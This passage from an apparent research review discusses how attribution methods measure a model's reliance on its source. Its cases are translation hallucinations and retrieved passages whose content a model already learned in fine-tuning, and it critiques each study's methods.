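They then gave an English–French model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix. The source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was a single random token. Models trained with Minimum Risk Training, which uses the model's own translations, kept a higher source contribution. Wang and Sennrich had found in 2020 that this training reduces hallucinations. More training data also led to higher source contributions, concentrated on fewer words.

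These results are what one would expect if LRP tracks reliance on the source. But random prefixes only imitate the conditions for hallucination, and Voita and colleagues did not check reliance in another way, such as changing the source sentence while keeping the prefix fixed and observing the output. They also counted only positive contributions after the patterns looked unreasonable in maps that included negative ones, so plausibility influenced a choice that was meant to make the attributions faithful.

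Their results also show that the source contribution falls as the translation gets longer, so in ordinary sentences "river" may have a smaller share of the total when "Ufer" is near the end than when it is near the beginning. Difficult and easy examples should therefore have the target word at about the same position, or the share should be calculated over the source words alone.

In the Romanian–English study, Tang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the model's own translations. They had no manual labels for hallucinations, so they compared 567 translations rated below 25 out of 100 for quality with 3,134 rated above 85. The average entropy of the source attributions was 3.91 for the bad translations and 3.51 for the good ones, meaning that attribution was more spread out when the model was probably hallucinating. More attribution on the words around the aligned word can therefore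 be a sign that the model is failing rather than using context well.

The difference is modest given the standard deviation of about 0.5 within each group. A classifier that used this entropy and other features of the maps to identify hallucinated tokens reached an F1 score of only 0.61. Its labels were crude, though, because every token of a bad translation counted as hallucinated, and some translations may have been rated low for other kinds of errors. Longer sentences can also have higher entropy, so an unequal mix of lengths could explain part of the difference. Voita and colleagues avoided that problem by using sentences of equal length.

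Tang and colleagues then trained the model to keep attribution entropy low. They measured BLEU by translating the output back into Romanian and comparing it with the source. It rose to 24.5 for the bad group and 44.9 for the good group, compared with 10.7 and 35.3 after further training without the entropy term. The gain in both groups suggests a general improvement as well as fewer hallucinations. But rewarding concentrated attributions could discourage a model from using "river" to interpret "bank", and this would barely affect BLEU.

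Hallucinations are an extreme form of neglect. A model that hallucinates text about an EU directive has ignored the whole source sentence, while one that writes "Bank" for a riverbank may have used "bank" and missed only "river". A method could detect the first problem and still be useless for the second.

### Answers the model already knows

A model can also make little use of a helpful passage because it already knows its content. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving three language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, questions about cybersecurity along with six relevant passages. They then fine-tuned the models on the source texts of three of the passages and compared the attributions before and after.

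Scores from the three methods based on the answer's likelihood moved towards lower values after fine-tuning. The distribution of scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly. The passage rankings changed for all four methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so in the worst cases little of the original ranking was left. The experiment had no control with fine-tuning on unrelated texts, so it is unknown how much the rankings would change in that case.

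Trinh and colleagues call the lower scores unfaithful because the passages still support the answer. But a passage can support an answer without the model relying on it. If the fine-tuned model gives the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly reflects the effect of removing it. The only mistake would be to conclude that the passage is irrelevant to the question. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate passages whose content the model had learned in fine-tuning from passages that were new to it. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods were not designed for this task, and the researchers had to add rules to turn scores into labels, but the scores did no better when the researchers varied the threshold.

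A language model might also ignore "river" when it translates a sentence that appeared in its training data with a published translation. It might write "Das Ufer" from memory, and an attribution map that gives "river" no weight would then be accurate. Replacing "river" with "investment" could then mislead, because the altered sentence no longer matches the memorised one, and that alone might change the log-odds. Replacing "river" with "stream" also breaks the match but keeps the meaning of "bank". If both swaps change the log-odds by a similar amount, the model more likely relied on memory than on "river" as a cue.
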